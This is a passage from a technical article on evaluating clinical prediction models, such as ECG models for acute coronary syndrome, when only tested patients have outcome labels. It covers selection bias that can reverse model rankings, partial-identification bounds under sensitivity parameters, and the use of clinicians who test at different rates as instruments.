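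Only about a quarter of patients with the syndrome show typical ST elevation on their first ECG, according to *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model detecting acute coronary occlusion*. Many of the others have a normal tracing or vague changes, so a normal ECG does not rule the syndrome out. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* reports that a quarter to a third of patients with NSTEMI have a blocked artery that conventional ECG rules often miss. Cardiologists increasingly group these patients with most STEMI cases under the name occlusion infarction. Software can find some of the cases that doctors miss. A neural network described in *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 for occlusion infarctions and at least 0.87 for other infarctions.

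Unstable angina is harder to diagnose, and *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram prediction model* states that an ECG alone is not enough. Schubert and colleagues trained a separate model for each condition on patients at a hospital in Chongqing, China, all of whom had an angiogram. On other patients from the same hospital, the AUROC was 0.908 for STEMI, 0.866 for occlusion infarction, 0.737 for NSTEMI and 0.618 for unstable angina.

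### When a normal ECG signals disease

Suppose the disease has a form that the ECG can detect and a form that it cannot. Undetectable disease is equally common whatever the ECG looks like, and π is the share of patients who have it. Among patients with ECG x, let a(x) be the probability of a test for those with undetectable disease and b(x) the probability for everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the odds of undetectable disease are

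among the tested: π / (1 − π) × a(x) / b(x)

among the untested: π / (1 − π) × (1 − a(x)) / (1 − b(x)).

A patient with an alarming ECG will probably have an angiogram even if nothing else is alarming, so a(x) and b(x) are both high and their ratio is close to 1. A patient with a normal-looking ECG will have one only if something else is alarming, such as severe pain or a raised troponin. This makes b(x) small, but a(x) is much larger if undetectable disease tends to cause such signs. Undetectable disease is then common among tested patients with normal ECGs and rare among untested ones, although it is unrelated to the ECG in the full population.

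In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have a normal-looking ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. In each group, 100 patients have undetectable disease. Another 20 in the normal group and 200 in the abnormal group have detectable disease. Clinicians test 80% of the abnormal group, regardless of disease. In the normal group, they test 80% of the patients with undetectable disease and 5% of the other patients.

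| | Normal-looking ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Diseased, either form | 120 (12%) | 300 (30%) |
| Tested | 125 | 800 |
| Diseased among the tested | 81 (65%) | 240 (30%) |
| Untested | 875 | 200 |
| Diseased among the untested | 39 (4%) | 60 (30%) |

Among tested patients, those with a normal ECG are more than twice as likely to have the disease as those with an abnormal one. The confounding function δ is about −60 percentage points for a normal ECG and zero for an abnormal one.

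The ranking does not reverse every time clinicians use outside information. Take a normal-looking ECG, x_L, and an abnormal one, x_H. Write p_R(x) for the probability of detectable disease, and p_U(x) for the probability of undetectable disease among tested patients. The ranking among the tested reverses when

p_U(x_L) − p_U(x_H) > p_R(x_H) − p_R(x_L).

The excess of undetectable disease among patients with normal ECGs must be larger than the excess of detectable disease among patients with abnormal ECGs. In the example, the first excess is 64% − 10% = 54 percentage points and the second is 20% − 2% = 18 percentage points. The condition is approximate because it assumes that nobody has both forms of disease and that testing does not change the link between the ECG and detectable disease.

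A model trained on the tested patients would learn to give normal ECGs the higher score. Its AUROC would be 0.59 among the tested, 0.27 among the untested and 0.36 among all 2,000. A model that scored ECGs the opposite way would have AUROCs of 0.41, 0.73 and 0.64. An evaluator with labels only for tested patients would therefore choose the first model, although it performs worse across all 2,000.

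### Reversal in a simulation

Schubert and colleagues represent each ECG as a number from 0 (most normal) to 1 (most abnormal). Among patients without undetectable disease, the probability of detectable disease rises from 5% at 0 to 35% at 1. Clinicians also see a sign that is not among the model's inputs. It is present in 90% of patients with undetectable disease and 10% of other patients. Clinicians test 90% of patients with the sign. Among patients without it, the testing rate rises from 5% at 0 to 90% at 1.

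That rule applies at a selection strength of 1. At a strength of 0, clinicians test a random half of the patients, and values in between mix the two rules. The researchers calculated the exact risk among tested patients for each ECG value and used it as the score, so errors in fitting a model do not affect the results.

They first fixed the undetectable share at 70% of all cases. As selection strengthened, the AUROC among the untested rose slightly, because testing removed undetectable cases from that group and left a larger share of cases that the ECG could reveal. Beyond a strength of about 0.4, the AUROC fell sharply, dropping below chance near 0.6 and reaching 0.38 at full strength. At that strength, the simulation's formulas give tested patients a risk of 75% at the most normal ECG value and 56% at the most abnormal. The corresponding risks for untested patients are 14% and 56%.

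With selective testing at full strength, the AUROC fell below chance once undetectable cases made up about 35–40% of the total. A score for detectable disease alone stayed above chance in every setting. The ranking reversed only when selective testing and undetectable disease were both present.

Some of these settings are extreme. When 70% of cases are undetectable, about 45% of all simulated patients have the disease, whereas Rao and colleagues note that most people who come to an emergency department with chest pain do not have acute coronary syndrome. The simulation shows that a reversal is possible, but its AUROC of 0.38 cannot be used to estimate how severe the reversal would be in a hospital.

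### Weights in training and in evaluation

The weighting results described earlier come from a further experiment on this simulation. The AUROC was 0.378 with weights based on the model's input alone and 0.638 with weights based on the true testing probabilities. In each of ten repetitions, the researchers trained models on about 18,800 tested patients, using weights of (1 − e)/e, and checked the predictions on other patients who had not been tested.

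Weights based on the input alone have no effect because, as in the earlier troponin example, all patients with the same ECG receive the same weight. True weights also depend on the sign that clinicians saw. They give more weight to tested patients who lacked the sign, so the weighted risk at each ECG value matches that of untested patients.

Training only on detectable disease, without weights, also gave an AUROC of 0.638, but the predicted probabilities were less accurate. Their average squared error was 0.214, compared with 0.183 for the true weights, because the model ignored the undetectable cases. This approach also needs labels that separate the two forms of disease.

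Weighting tested patients by their ECG alone does change the measured performance, because the AUROC depends on how many patients have each kind of ECG. In the example of 2,000 patients, each tested patient with a normal ECG would count as 8 patients and each one with an abnormal ECG as 1.25. The AUROC of the reversed model would rise from 0.59 to 0.67, further from its true value of 0.36. As in training, the weights can correct the error only if they are also based on the information that prompted the tests.

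### Results from one emergency department

The hospital data come from a public set of ECGs that an urban academic hospital recorded in its emergency department. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same source and dates it from January 2010 to May 2015. Schubert and colleagues compare 2,437 encounters where the patient had a catheterisation within 10 days with 65,854 where the patient had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test.

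Revascularisation followed within 10 days in 32.7% of the catheterised encounters. The untested patients have no such label, so the researchers substituted a follow-up outcome, major adverse cardiac events within 30 days. Nercessian and colleagues list three kinds of event in these data: heart muscle damage after a delayed diagnosis, as indicated by troponin; dangerous heart rhythms; and death from any cause. At least one of these occurred in 49.7% of the catheterised encounters and 12.7% of the untested ones.

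Three of the models, ST-MEM, ECGFounder and ECGFlow, are neural networks that their developers had already trained on large collections of ECGs. Schubert and colleagues trained them further on the catheterised patients to predict revascularisation. They also applied the Chongqing models to this hospital without retraining. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Model, or form it was trained to detect | Revascularisation, catheterised | Adverse events, catheterised | Adverse events, untested |
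|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | not reported | 0.478 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | not reported | 0.422 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | not reported | 0.381 |
| Occlusion infarction | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |

The three networks looked useful among catheterised patients, but among untested patients they ranked those who had adverse events below those who didn't more often than not. They did the same for death alone, with AUROCs from 0.387 to 0.442. Random error is unlikely to explain this, since even the confidence interval for ST-MEM's AUROC of 0.478 for adverse events ends at 0.495, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

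The researchers also divided the untested patients into ten equal groups by each model's score. From the lowest group to the highest, the rate of adverse events rose from 2.7% to 30.5% for the occlusion model and fell from 34.3% to 5.7% for the unstable angina model. For the model of the whole syndrome, the rates formed a U-shaped curve. Schubert and colleagues interpret the U shape as a mixture of real signs of infarction and misleading associations from patients whom doctors tested despite a reassuring ECG.

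### Other explanations for the reversal

This pattern fits the proposed mechanism, whose main premise is realistic, because doctors need some other reason to catheterise a patient whose ECG looks normal. But the comparison for the three networks involves different outcomes as well as different patients, and a model can predict revascularisation well and adverse events badly in the same people. Since the study does not report how well the networks predicted adverse events in catheterised patients, ECGFlow's drop from 0.740 to 0.381 could come from either difference.

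The change of outcome could reverse the ranking by itself, even without any undetectable disease. Some patients have a catheterisation because of heart failure or a dangerous rhythm. They may have a very abnormal ECG, clear coronary arteries and a high risk of death. A network trained to predict revascularisation would learn to give such ECGs a low score, and would rank similar untested patients below healthier ones.

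The unstable angina model has a related problem. Of the 14,367 ECGs in its training set, 4,977 came from patients with unstable angina. The other 9,390 served as negative examples, and 2,135 of these (23%) came from patients with an infarction. The model may have learned to treat signs of an infarction as evidence against unstable angina, which is correct for its task but gives low scores to people with damaged hearts. Its ranking was reversed even among tested patients, with an AUROC of 0.402 for adverse events in the catheterised group and 0.462 for the whole syndrome in Chongqing. The lower value among untested patients, 0.310, is compatible with the proposed mechanism but may also reflect a different mix of events.

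Many events among the untested were probably unrelated to a missed diagnosis. Three quarters of the encounters with an event involved a raised troponin, which has many causes. Emergency Medicine Cases' *Episode 128 Low Risk Chest Pain* (2019) cites a study of 615 patients with raised troponin in which only 56% had acute coronary syndrome. It adds that a raised level predicts death whether the cause is a coronary clot, sepsis, a clot in the lung, or kidney or heart failure. In some cases, doctors may also have recognised an infarction but decided that the patient was too frail for a catheter. Still, some untested patients surely did have missed disease, since Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022) found that doctors test some patients too readily for heart attacks and others too little.

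Two further analyses would help distinguish these explanations. If the three networks also ranked adverse events worse than chance among catheterised patients, the change of outcome would be the more likely cause. If an unstable angina model trained without the infarctions still gave a reversed ranking among untested patients, the proposed mechanism would be more credible.

### Accuracy for the syndrome itself

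None of the AUROCs for untested patients measures how well a model detects acute coronary syndrome. Let r be the share of patients with adverse events whose event resulted from missed disease. The AUROC for adverse events is then

r × A_missed + (1 − r) × A_other,

where A_missed is the probability that the model scores a random patient with such an event above a random patient without any event, and A_other is the same probability for the remaining events. Suppose that r is 20% and that A_other for ECGFlow is 0.30. Its AUROC of 0.381 would then imply an A_missed of about 0.70, so the network would rank missed disease quite well. If A_other were 0.40 instead, A_missed would be about 0.31. The records contain neither r nor A_other. They also cannot identify patients who had the syndrome, went home and suffered no event within 30 days.

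The same uncertainty applies to the occlusion model's 0.709, because signs of heart damage on an ECG may predict death from many causes. Even so, the AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients would mislead a hospital planning to use one of the three networks to find untested patients at risk of an adverse cardiac event, because the untested patients who went on to have an event tended to have lower scores than those who did not, whatever the cause of the reversal.

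## Bounds on performance under limited confounding

An evaluator who cannot determine a model's performance from the records may still be able to work out how good or bad it could be. This is called partial identification, where the data and the assumptions limit a quantity to a range of values.

Economists developed much of the theory. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces the idea back about a century, to bounds on regressions with badly measured variables. She dates the systematic programme to Charles Manski's work from 1989 onwards. The analyst first finds the range of values that the data allow with almost no assumptions, then adds assumptions step by step and reports how much each narrows the range. The assumptions may eventually narrow it to a single value, but that is not the goal.

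A range is sharp if it contains every value that the data and assumptions allow, and no others. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, describes sharp bounds as the most anyone could hope to learn from unlimited data. Only different data or stronger assumptions can narrow them.

### Worst-case bounds

Manski's worst-case bounds require no assumptions about the untested patients, who may all be diseased or all healthy. In the example cohort, clinicians found 80 cases in the flagged group and left 40 patients untested, so between 80 and 120 flagged patients have the disease. They found 4 cases in the unflagged group and left 720 patients untested, so between 4 and 724 unflagged patients have it.

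Sensitivity is lowest if none of the 40 and all of the 720 have the disease, which gives 80/(80 + 724), or 10.0%. It is highest if all of the 40 and none of the 720 have it, which gives 120/(120 + 4), or 96.8%.

PPV has a much narrower range, from 40% to 60%, because clinicians tested most of the flagged patients. The width of the worst-case range for a simple proportion like PPV equals the share of patients without a test, here 40 of the 200 flagged patients.

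The range for sensitivity is wide, but it rules out a claim that the model catches 98% of cases. Sensitivity can be at the lower end only if all 720 patients whom doctors chose not to test have the disease. That is implausible for a bloodstream infection, but the evaluator needs an assumption to exclude it.

### Limiting the odds of disease among the untested

A common assumption is that untested patients may differ from similar tested patients, but only up to a limit. The sensitivity parameter Γ (gamma) sets this limit on the odds of disease. For every kind of patient x,

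1/Γ ≤ [μ0(x) / (1 − μ0(x))] ÷ [μ1(x) / (1 − μ1(x))] ≤ Γ.

Γ = 1 is the same as ignorability, and as Γ grows, the range approaches the worst-case bounds. With Γ = 2, the calculation for the example cohort is:

1. Half of the tested flagged patients had the disease, so their odds are 1. The odds among the 40 untested flagged patients are between 1/2 and 2, a probability of 33.3% to 66.7%. Between 13.3 and 26.7 of them have the disease.
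2. Of the tested unflagged patients, 4 had the disease and 76 did not, so their odds are 1/19. The odds among the 720 untested unflagged patients are between 1/38 and 2/19, a probability of 2.6% to 9.5%. Between 18.5 and 68.6 of them have the disease.
3. Adding the known cases gives 93.3 to 106.7 diseased patients in the flagged group and 22.5 to 72.6 in the unflagged group.
4. The lowest sensitivity is 93.3/(93.3 + 72.6), or 56.3%. The highest is 106.7/(106.7 + 22.5), or 82.6%.

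The table repeats the calculation for other limits.

| Γ | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.4% | 88.4% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 62.9–78.5% | 87.7–88.9% | 48.0–52.0% |
| 2 | 56.3–82.6% | 87.2–89.3% | 46.7–53.3% |
| 3 | 46.8–87.0% | 86.4–89.7% | 45.0–55.0% |
| 5 | 36.0–90.8% | 85.1–90.1% | 43.3–56.7% |
| No limit | 10.0–96.8% | 38.8–90.9% | 40.0–60.0% |

Specificity hardly changes for moderate values of Γ because there are over 800 healthy patients. Fifty extra hidden cases would change that number only slightly, although they would greatly change the number of diseased patients.

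These ranges treat the proportions among tested patients as exact, so they don't include sampling error. With 1,000 patients and Γ = 2, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the whole range runs from about 33% to 97%. It is this wide mostly because clinicians found only 4 cases among the unflagged patients. With a million patients, the interval would run from 55.5% to 83.1%, barely wider than the range itself.

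### When the limit is wrong

The true value may lie outside the range if Γ is too small. In the version of the cohort where clinicians relied partly on unrecorded signs, the odds of disease among unflagged patients were 4.4 times as high in those who were tested as in those who were not. An evaluator who chose Γ = 2 would report a sensitivity between 34.6% and 62.8%, although the true figure is 71.4%.

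Mansouri found the same failure with real data. In his loan experiment, the rule for hiding outcomes corresponded to Γ = 3, so he knew both the right limit and each model's true performance. For every value of Γ he tried below 2, the estimated range missed the true value in all 20 rounds. With Γ = 3, the range contained the true value in 11 to 14 of the 20 rounds, depending on the model and the measure. Widening the range to allow for estimation error raised this to 19 or 20 rounds.

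When none of the tested patients in a group has the disease, their odds of disease are zero, and multiplying by any finite Γ still gives zero. If clinicians had found no cases among the 80 tested unflagged patients, the formula would imply that none of the 720 untested ones had the disease either, even with Γ = 100. An evaluator can avoid this false certainty by allowing for sampling error in μ1(x) before applying Γ.

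Γ also cannot replace positivity, because a group in which nobody was tested has no μ1(x) to compare with. In another of Mansouri's analyses, 180,903 of 390,644 loan applicants had credit scores below the lender's minimum, and none of them had received a loan. He had to extend a regression fitted to borrowers to cover these applicants, which required an assumption beyond Γ.

### A general framework for bounds

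Rambachan and colleagues express such assumptions as limits on the confounding function δ(x). The evaluator chooses a lower limit δ_low(x) and an upper limit δ_high(x), which may differ between kinds of patient. Setting both limits to zero gives ignorability, while setting them to −μ1(x) and 1 − μ1(x) gives the worst-case bounds.

The framework also allows one-sided assumptions. An evaluator might assume only that untested patients are no more likely to be ill than similar tested ones, so that δ_high(x) is 0 and δ_low(x) is −μ1(x). In the example cohort, at most 20 of the 40 untested flagged patients and 36 of the 720 untested unflagged ones then have the disease, so sensitivity is between 66.7% (80/120) and 96.2% (100/104). This assumption raises the lower bound from 10.0% to 66.7%, but it would be wrong where doctors withhold a test from frail patients. Rambachan and colleagues also derive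 bounding functions from proxy outcomes and from instrumental variables, such as the random assignment of cases to decision makers.

For measures of the form E[b0(X) + b1(X)Y], the bounds follow from the earlier error term, E[b1(X)(1 − e(X))δ(X)]. To find the highest possible value, the evaluator uses δ_high(x) wherever b1(x) is positive and δ_low(x) wherever it is negative. For the lowest value, she does the reverse.

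For calibration in a score bin, b1(x) is never negative, so the observed frequency of disease is highest when every untested patient in the bin is as likely to be ill as the assumption allows. For squared error, b1(x) is 1 − 2h(x), which changes sign at a predicted risk of 50%. The error is therefore largest when untested patients with predictions below 50% are as likely to be ill as the assumption allows, and those with predictions above 50% are as likely to be healthy as it allows.

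Suppose the model in the example predicts 50% for flagged patients and 5% for unflagged ones. The weighted estimate of its average squared error is 0.088. Flagged patients add no uncertainty, because b1 is zero for them. Unflagged patients make up 80% of the cohort, 90% of them have no test, and b1 is 0.9 for them. With Γ = 2, δ_high is 9.5% − 5%, or about 0.045, so the error could be up to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.045 = 0.029 higher. The same calculation with δ_low shows that it could be up to 0.016 lower. The average squared error is therefore between 0.072 and 0.117.

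### Why sensitivity needs an optimisation

True and false positive rates are harder to bound because δ(x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For sensitivity, a hidden case in the flagged group increases both.

If the evaluator bounded the two shares separately with Γ = 2, she would find 93.3 to 106.7 flagged cases and 115.8 to 179.2 cases in total. Dividing the extremes would give a sensitivity between 52.1% and 92.1%. This range is valid but wider than it should be, because its upper end uses 26.7 hidden cases among the flagged patients in the numerator and only 13.3 in the denominator. The sharp range, 56.3% to 82.6%, uses the same number in both places.

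The sharp range is easy to find for a yes-or-no flag. Sensitivity is lowest when hidden disease is as rare as possible among flagged patients and as common as possible among unflagged ones, and highest in the opposite case. Other measures use the score itself. For example, the average score among diseased patients is highest when hidden disease is as common as possible above some cut-off score and as rare as possible below it, but the evaluator does not know the cut-off in advance. Rambachan and colleagues find the range by solving a linear programme, which computers can do quickly. In their simulations with 500 to 2,500 cases, the estimated bounds on the true positive rate were off by at most 0.004 on average.

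Bounding the true and false positive rates at each threshold and calculating the area under the resulting curves gives a range for AUROC. This range may be wider than necessary, because the values of the hidden outcomes that give the worst rates at one threshold may not do so at another.

### How the sensitivity models differ

Researchers who compare treatments have several similar models, but most of them limit how unrecorded information affects the decision instead of how the outcomes differ. Rosenbaum's model, applied to testing, assumes that the odds of being tested differ by a factor of at most Γ between a diseased and a healthy patient with the same recorded covariates. By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to the limit on the odds of disease. In the cohort with 72 hidden cases, for example, clinicians tested 4 of the 76 diseased unflagged patients, odds of 4/72, and 76 of the 724 healthy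 ones, odds of 76/648. These odds differ by a factor of 2.1, as do the odds of disease among the tested (4/76) and the untested (72/648).

Zhiqiang Tan introduced the marginal sensitivity model in 2006, and much of the recent literature centres on it, according to *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026). In Rambachan and colleagues' version, the model compares the odds of being tested among diseased patients, and separately among healthy ones, with the odds among all patients who have the same recorded covariates. Their main example instead limits the ratio of the two disease probabilities, μ0(x)/μ1(x), and they show that the other two models imply such a limit.

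In the example cohort, a limit of 2 means something slightly different in each model.

| A factor of at most 2 between | Disease among untested flagged patients | Disease among untested unflagged patients | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of disease, untested and tested (equivalent to Rosenbaum's model) | 33.3–66.7% | 2.6–9.5% | 56.3–82.6% |
| Odds of a test, given disease status and overall (marginal sensitivity model) | 25–75% | 2.5–10% | 54.2–83.3% |
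| Probabilities of disease, untested and tested | 25–100% | 2.5–10% | 54.2–84.5% |

Limiting the ratio of odds and limiting the ratio of probabilities give nearly the same bounds where disease is rare, because odds and probabilities are then almost equal. The bounds differ more in the flagged group, where doubling a probability of 50% allows every untested patient to be ill. Readers comparing two evaluations that both use a limit of 2 should therefore check whether each limit applies to odds or probabilities.

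### Breakdown values

An evaluator can also start from a conclusion and find its breakdown value, the largest Γ at which the records still support it. In the example cohort, the lower bound on sensitivity falls to 50% when Γ is about 2.6. Apart from sampling error, the model therefore catches at least half of all cases as long as the odds of disease differ by no more than a factor of about 2.6.

Rambachan and colleagues calculated a breakdown value for a credit score, using 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only about a third of these led to a loan, so the bank could not observe whether the other applicants would have defaulted. The researchers assumed that applicants without a loan were between 1 and Γ times as likely to default as borrowers with the same recorded covariates. At Γ = 1, the score's AUROC was 0.637. At Γ = 1.5, it could be between 0.575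 and 0.705.

They then compared applicants below and above the median income. Assuming ignorability, the score's average squared error was 0.169 in the lower-income group and 0.136 in the higher-income group. The ranges for the two groups began to overlap at Γ = 1.69. For the score to be equally accurate for both groups, some applicants without loans would therefore have to have been at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. The AUROCs of the two groups were much closer, 0.616 and 0.603, and their ranges already overlapped at Γ = 1.25.

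When two models score the same patients, their performance ranges may overlap even though one model is certainly better, because the extremes of the two ranges may never occur together. Mansouri therefore treats non-overlapping ranges as sufficient but not necessary to show that one model is better.

Models A and B from the earlier example, which disagree about 200 patients, illustrate the direct comparison. At Γ = 1.7, at least 28 of the patients flagged only by A have the disease, and at most 28 of those flagged only by B do. A is therefore the better model up to a Γ of about 1.7, even though the ranges for the two models' sensitivities may overlap at much smaller values.

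### Average loss in the worst cases

A model with good average performance may still make a few very large errors, and some of these may be for patients without a label. Mansouri derives bounds for the average loss in the worst cases, for example the 5% of patients with the largest losses. Financial analysts call this measure conditional value-at-risk.

His simplest example shows that the records may not be enough to rank even two trivial models. Suppose 25% of patients have a label, half of the labels are positive, and the records contain nothing else that distinguishes patients. One model predicts that everyone is healthy and the other that everyone is ill. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and the evaluator wants the average loss in the worst half of the population.

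Each model is wrong for half of the labelled patients, so its average loss in the worst half of them is 1. If all the unlabelled patients are healthy, the first model is wrong for only 12.5% of the population. These patients make up a quarter of the worst half, so its average loss there is 0.25, while the second model's is 1. If they are all ill instead, the two models' figures are swapped, although the records are identical in both cases.

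Mansouri proves exact bounds on performance when confounding is limited by Γ. From the prediction, the evaluator can calculate two possible losses for an unlabelled patient, one if the patient is ill and one if the patient is healthy. For the upper bound, the evaluator gives the larger loss the highest probability that Γ allows, and for the lower bound, the lowest. Mansouri shows that the worst hidden outcomes are the same wherever the cut-off for the "worst cases" falls, because the cut-off does not change which of a patient's two losses is larger. The evaluator therefore has to search only for the best cut-off, a single number. Every value between the two bounds is also possible.

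For example, suppose a model predicts a risk of 20% for everyone, half the patients have a label, and a third of those are ill. With Γ = 2, between 20% and 50% of the unlabelled patients are ill, so between 26.7% and 41.7% of all patients are ill. The squared error is 0.64 for an ill patient and 0.04 for a healthy one. Ill patients therefore make up 53% to 83% of the half of patients with the largest errors, and the average loss in that half is between 0.36 and 0.54.

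Even with unlimited records, the evaluator could not narrow that range without changing the assumption. With a finite sample, she also has to estimate the ends of the range. Mansouri separates the two kinds of uncertainty by calculating the range first and then widening it for sampling error. He also finds that estimating the range requires an accurate model of μ1(x) whenever Γ is above 1. If that model is inaccurate, some error remains even when the testing model is exactly right, unlike with the doubly robust method under ignorability.

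### Choosing Γ

Since the records cannot reveal the true value of Γ, evaluators have to justify their choice in other ways.

One way to choose Γ is to hide a recorded covariate and measure how much confounding this creates. In the earlier ECG example, 20 of the 80 tested patients had the disease, odds of 1/3. Weighting by troponin gave an estimate of 40 cases among all 200 patients, which leaves 20 among the 120 untested, odds of 1/5. Leaving out troponin therefore has the same effect as a Γ of 1.67. If the evaluator believes that the clinicians' unrecorded impressions mattered no more than troponin did, she can argue for a Γ of about 1.7.

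In *Calibrated sensitivity models*, McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024) assume that unmeasured confounding is at most a chosen multiple of measured confounding. They point out that measuring confounding by leaving out one variable at a time can be misleading when several variables carry similar information. Removing one blood pressure reading changes little if X still contains ten others, so the evaluator may need to remove the whole group. Measured confounding is also an estimate, and accounting for its uncertainty can make a conclusion look either more or less robust. They warn that researchers could make a result look more robust by choosing weak covariates for the comparison, which increases the multiple needed to overturn the result.

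The main weakness of benchmarking is that the missing confounder need not resemble the recorded ones. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that benchmarks imply no bound on the missing confounder without a strong assumption that it does. Hospitals record troponin because it matters, so most individual facts they leave out probably matter less. But a doctor's impression of a patient combines many such facts, which together may matter more than any single test.

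Clinical knowledge can also help in choosing Γ. Suppose 10% of tested patients in a group have the disease, and experienced doctors think the figure among similar untested patients is between 5% and 20%. Mansouri gives a formula for the smallest Γ that covers such a range. The odds at 20% are 2.25 times those at 10%, and the odds at 10% are 2.11 times those at 5%, so the smallest Γ is 2.25.

When the doctors' range is lopsided, the evaluator should use it directly. In the earlier example, the doctors' range of 1% to 5% for untested unflagged patients gave a sensitivity of at least 71.4%. Γ would have to be 5.2 to cover the same range, but that value also allows untested patients to be much sicker than tested ones, a possibility no doctor had suggested. The lower bound on sensitivity would then fall to 38.6%.

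A small audit provides evidence about Γ. If the hospital tested a random 100 of the 720 untested unflagged patients and found 5 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the disease probability in this group would run from 1.6% to 11.3%. Compared with the 5% among those tested earlier, this interval corresponds to a Γ of about 3.2, before allowing for sampling error in the 5%. The sample has to be random, because results from patients selected by doctors describe only those patients. Mansouri adds that an audit of a broad group limits only the group's average. If the evaluator uses finer covariates, the difference could be larger in some subgroups. For the audited group, the evaluator can use the confidence interval directly, so Γ is mainly useful for extending the result to patients or hospitals without an audit.

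### Whether Γ only relocates the assumption

Someone who doubts ignorability can object that an evaluator who cannot show that Γ is 1 also cannot show that it is at most 2, since both claims are about patients whose outcomes nobody observed. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, criticise methods that assume such a limit for their "ad hoc specification of the sensitivity parameters", which can make the bounds very loose.

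Liu and colleagues propose an upper bound on a model's average loss that does not require the evaluator to choose Γ. The bound accounts for patients who are missing from a dataset altogether, for example because they never visited the hospital. The evaluator needs full data from the wider population on some of the variables that influenced selection, such as income, and only means and variances for the rest. She weights each patient by the variables with full data, then increases the weight by the largest factor that any value of the remaining selection variables could justify. The method assumes that, for the selected patients, the dataset includes every variable that influenced selection, which the evaluator cannot fully check. This assumption would fail if, for example, a patient's grey face influenced selection but nobody wrote it down.

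The objection is correct that no analysis of the records can remove the need for an untestable assumption, but Γ = 2 is a weaker assumption than ignorability. Ignorability requires the two disease probabilities to be exactly equal for every kind of patient, whereas Γ = 2 also allows them to differ by a limited amount. Anyone who accepts ignorability must therefore accept the range for Γ = 2, and many people who reject ignorability can accept it too.

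A stated range also lets readers see how much a conclusion depends on the choice of Γ. Molinari describes the aim of partial identification as making the roles of data and assumptions transparent. In the example cohort, a reader who thinks that Γ could be 3 can look up the range of 46.8% to 87.0% instead of accepting the evaluator's preferred value. She can also see that the choice greatly affects the bounds on sensitivity but barely affects those on specificity, which a single weighted estimate of 71.4% would not show.

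*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), an evaluation of AI for rare diseases, reports a range for the accuracy of a retrieval system because it is unknown how much contamination of the test data inflated that accuracy. The accuracy is between 5.2% and 24.4%, depending on how strict the control for contamination is. The paper presents this as a sensitivity range, not a confidence interval. The system outperforms five small language models under every control, but outperforms a frontier model only under the more lenient one.

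This reply is much weaker if the evaluator reports only one value of Γ, because she could choose one just below the breakdown value. It is more convincing if she reports the range for many values and explains which she considers plausible. A hospital that needs the model to catch at least half of all cases would then have to judge whether the odds of disease could differ by a factor of more than 2.6. Its doctors may disagree, but they can discuss the question in terms of the patients they decided not to test.

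## Extra information that can narrow the range

Choosing a limit such as Γ = 2 requires a judgement about patients whose outcomes nobody saw. Some hospitals can narrow the range with less guesswork, either because similar patients saw clinicians who test at different rates or because the hospital has data on what later happened to both tested and untested patients. Statisticians have also tried a third approach, which needs no new data but assumes that disease and testing follow equations of a particular form.

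### Clinicians who test at different rates

Suppose the team on duty affects whether a patient has a test but has nothing to do with whether she is ill. The team is then an instrument, a recorded variable Z that changes the probability of testing and has no other connection with the disease. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, list three conditions, which apply among patients with the same recorded covariates:

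- Relevance: some teams test more than others.
- Independence: the team a patient sees is unrelated to her disease status and to any unrecorded information about her.
- Exclusion: the team affects the label only by deciding whether there is one, so any two teams that tested the same patient would record the same result.

The records show whether the first condition holds. Random assignment guarantees the second.

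Suppose a hospital randomly assigns unflagged patients to team A or team B. Team A tests 10% of its patients, and 5% of those tests are positive. It has found the disease in 0.5% of its patients and left 90% untested, so between 0.5% and 90.5% of unflagged patients have the disease. Team B tests 60%, of whom 3% are positive, which gives a range of 1.8% to 41.8%. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have the same disease rate apart from chance, so team B's narrower range also applies to team A's patients.

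The table adds a team C that tests nearly everyone. The last column applies each range to the 800 unflagged patients in the example cohort, with 100 diseased patients in the flagged group as before.

| Team | Tested | Positive among the tested | Disease among all unflagged patients | Model's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 0.5–90.5% | 12.1–96.2% |
| B | 60% | 3% | 1.8–41.8% | 23.0–87.4% |
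| C | 95% | 2.5% | 2.4–7.4% | 62.9–84.0% |

An evaluator with data from several teams can combine their ranges by taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting range is sharp. Here it is the same as team C's range, but the two limits can come from different teams. If a team D tested only 30% of its patients but chose them well enough that 10% of those tested were positive, it would have found the disease in 3.0% of all its patients, and the combined range would be 3.0% to 7.4%. If it had found the disease in 9% of all its patients, the ranges would not overlap. Unless that was due to chance, the teams must have seen different kinds of patients or recorded the disease differently.

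The fall in yield from team A to team C is also evidence against ignorability. If each team's tested patients were representative of its untested ones, all three teams would find the same proportion of positives. Differences in yield between hospitals could arise because some had sicker patients, but random assignment rules out that explanation for the teams.

The method needs many patients per team. If dozens of clinicians each see a few patients, the highest lower limit will often come from a clinician who found unusually many cases by chance, and the range will be too narrow.

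### When several teams give a single value

Team B tests 50 percentage points more of its patients than team A and finds the disease in 1.3 points more of them. Dividing 1.3 by 50 gives a disease probability of 2.6%. This is a case of a formula that Chen and colleagues study,

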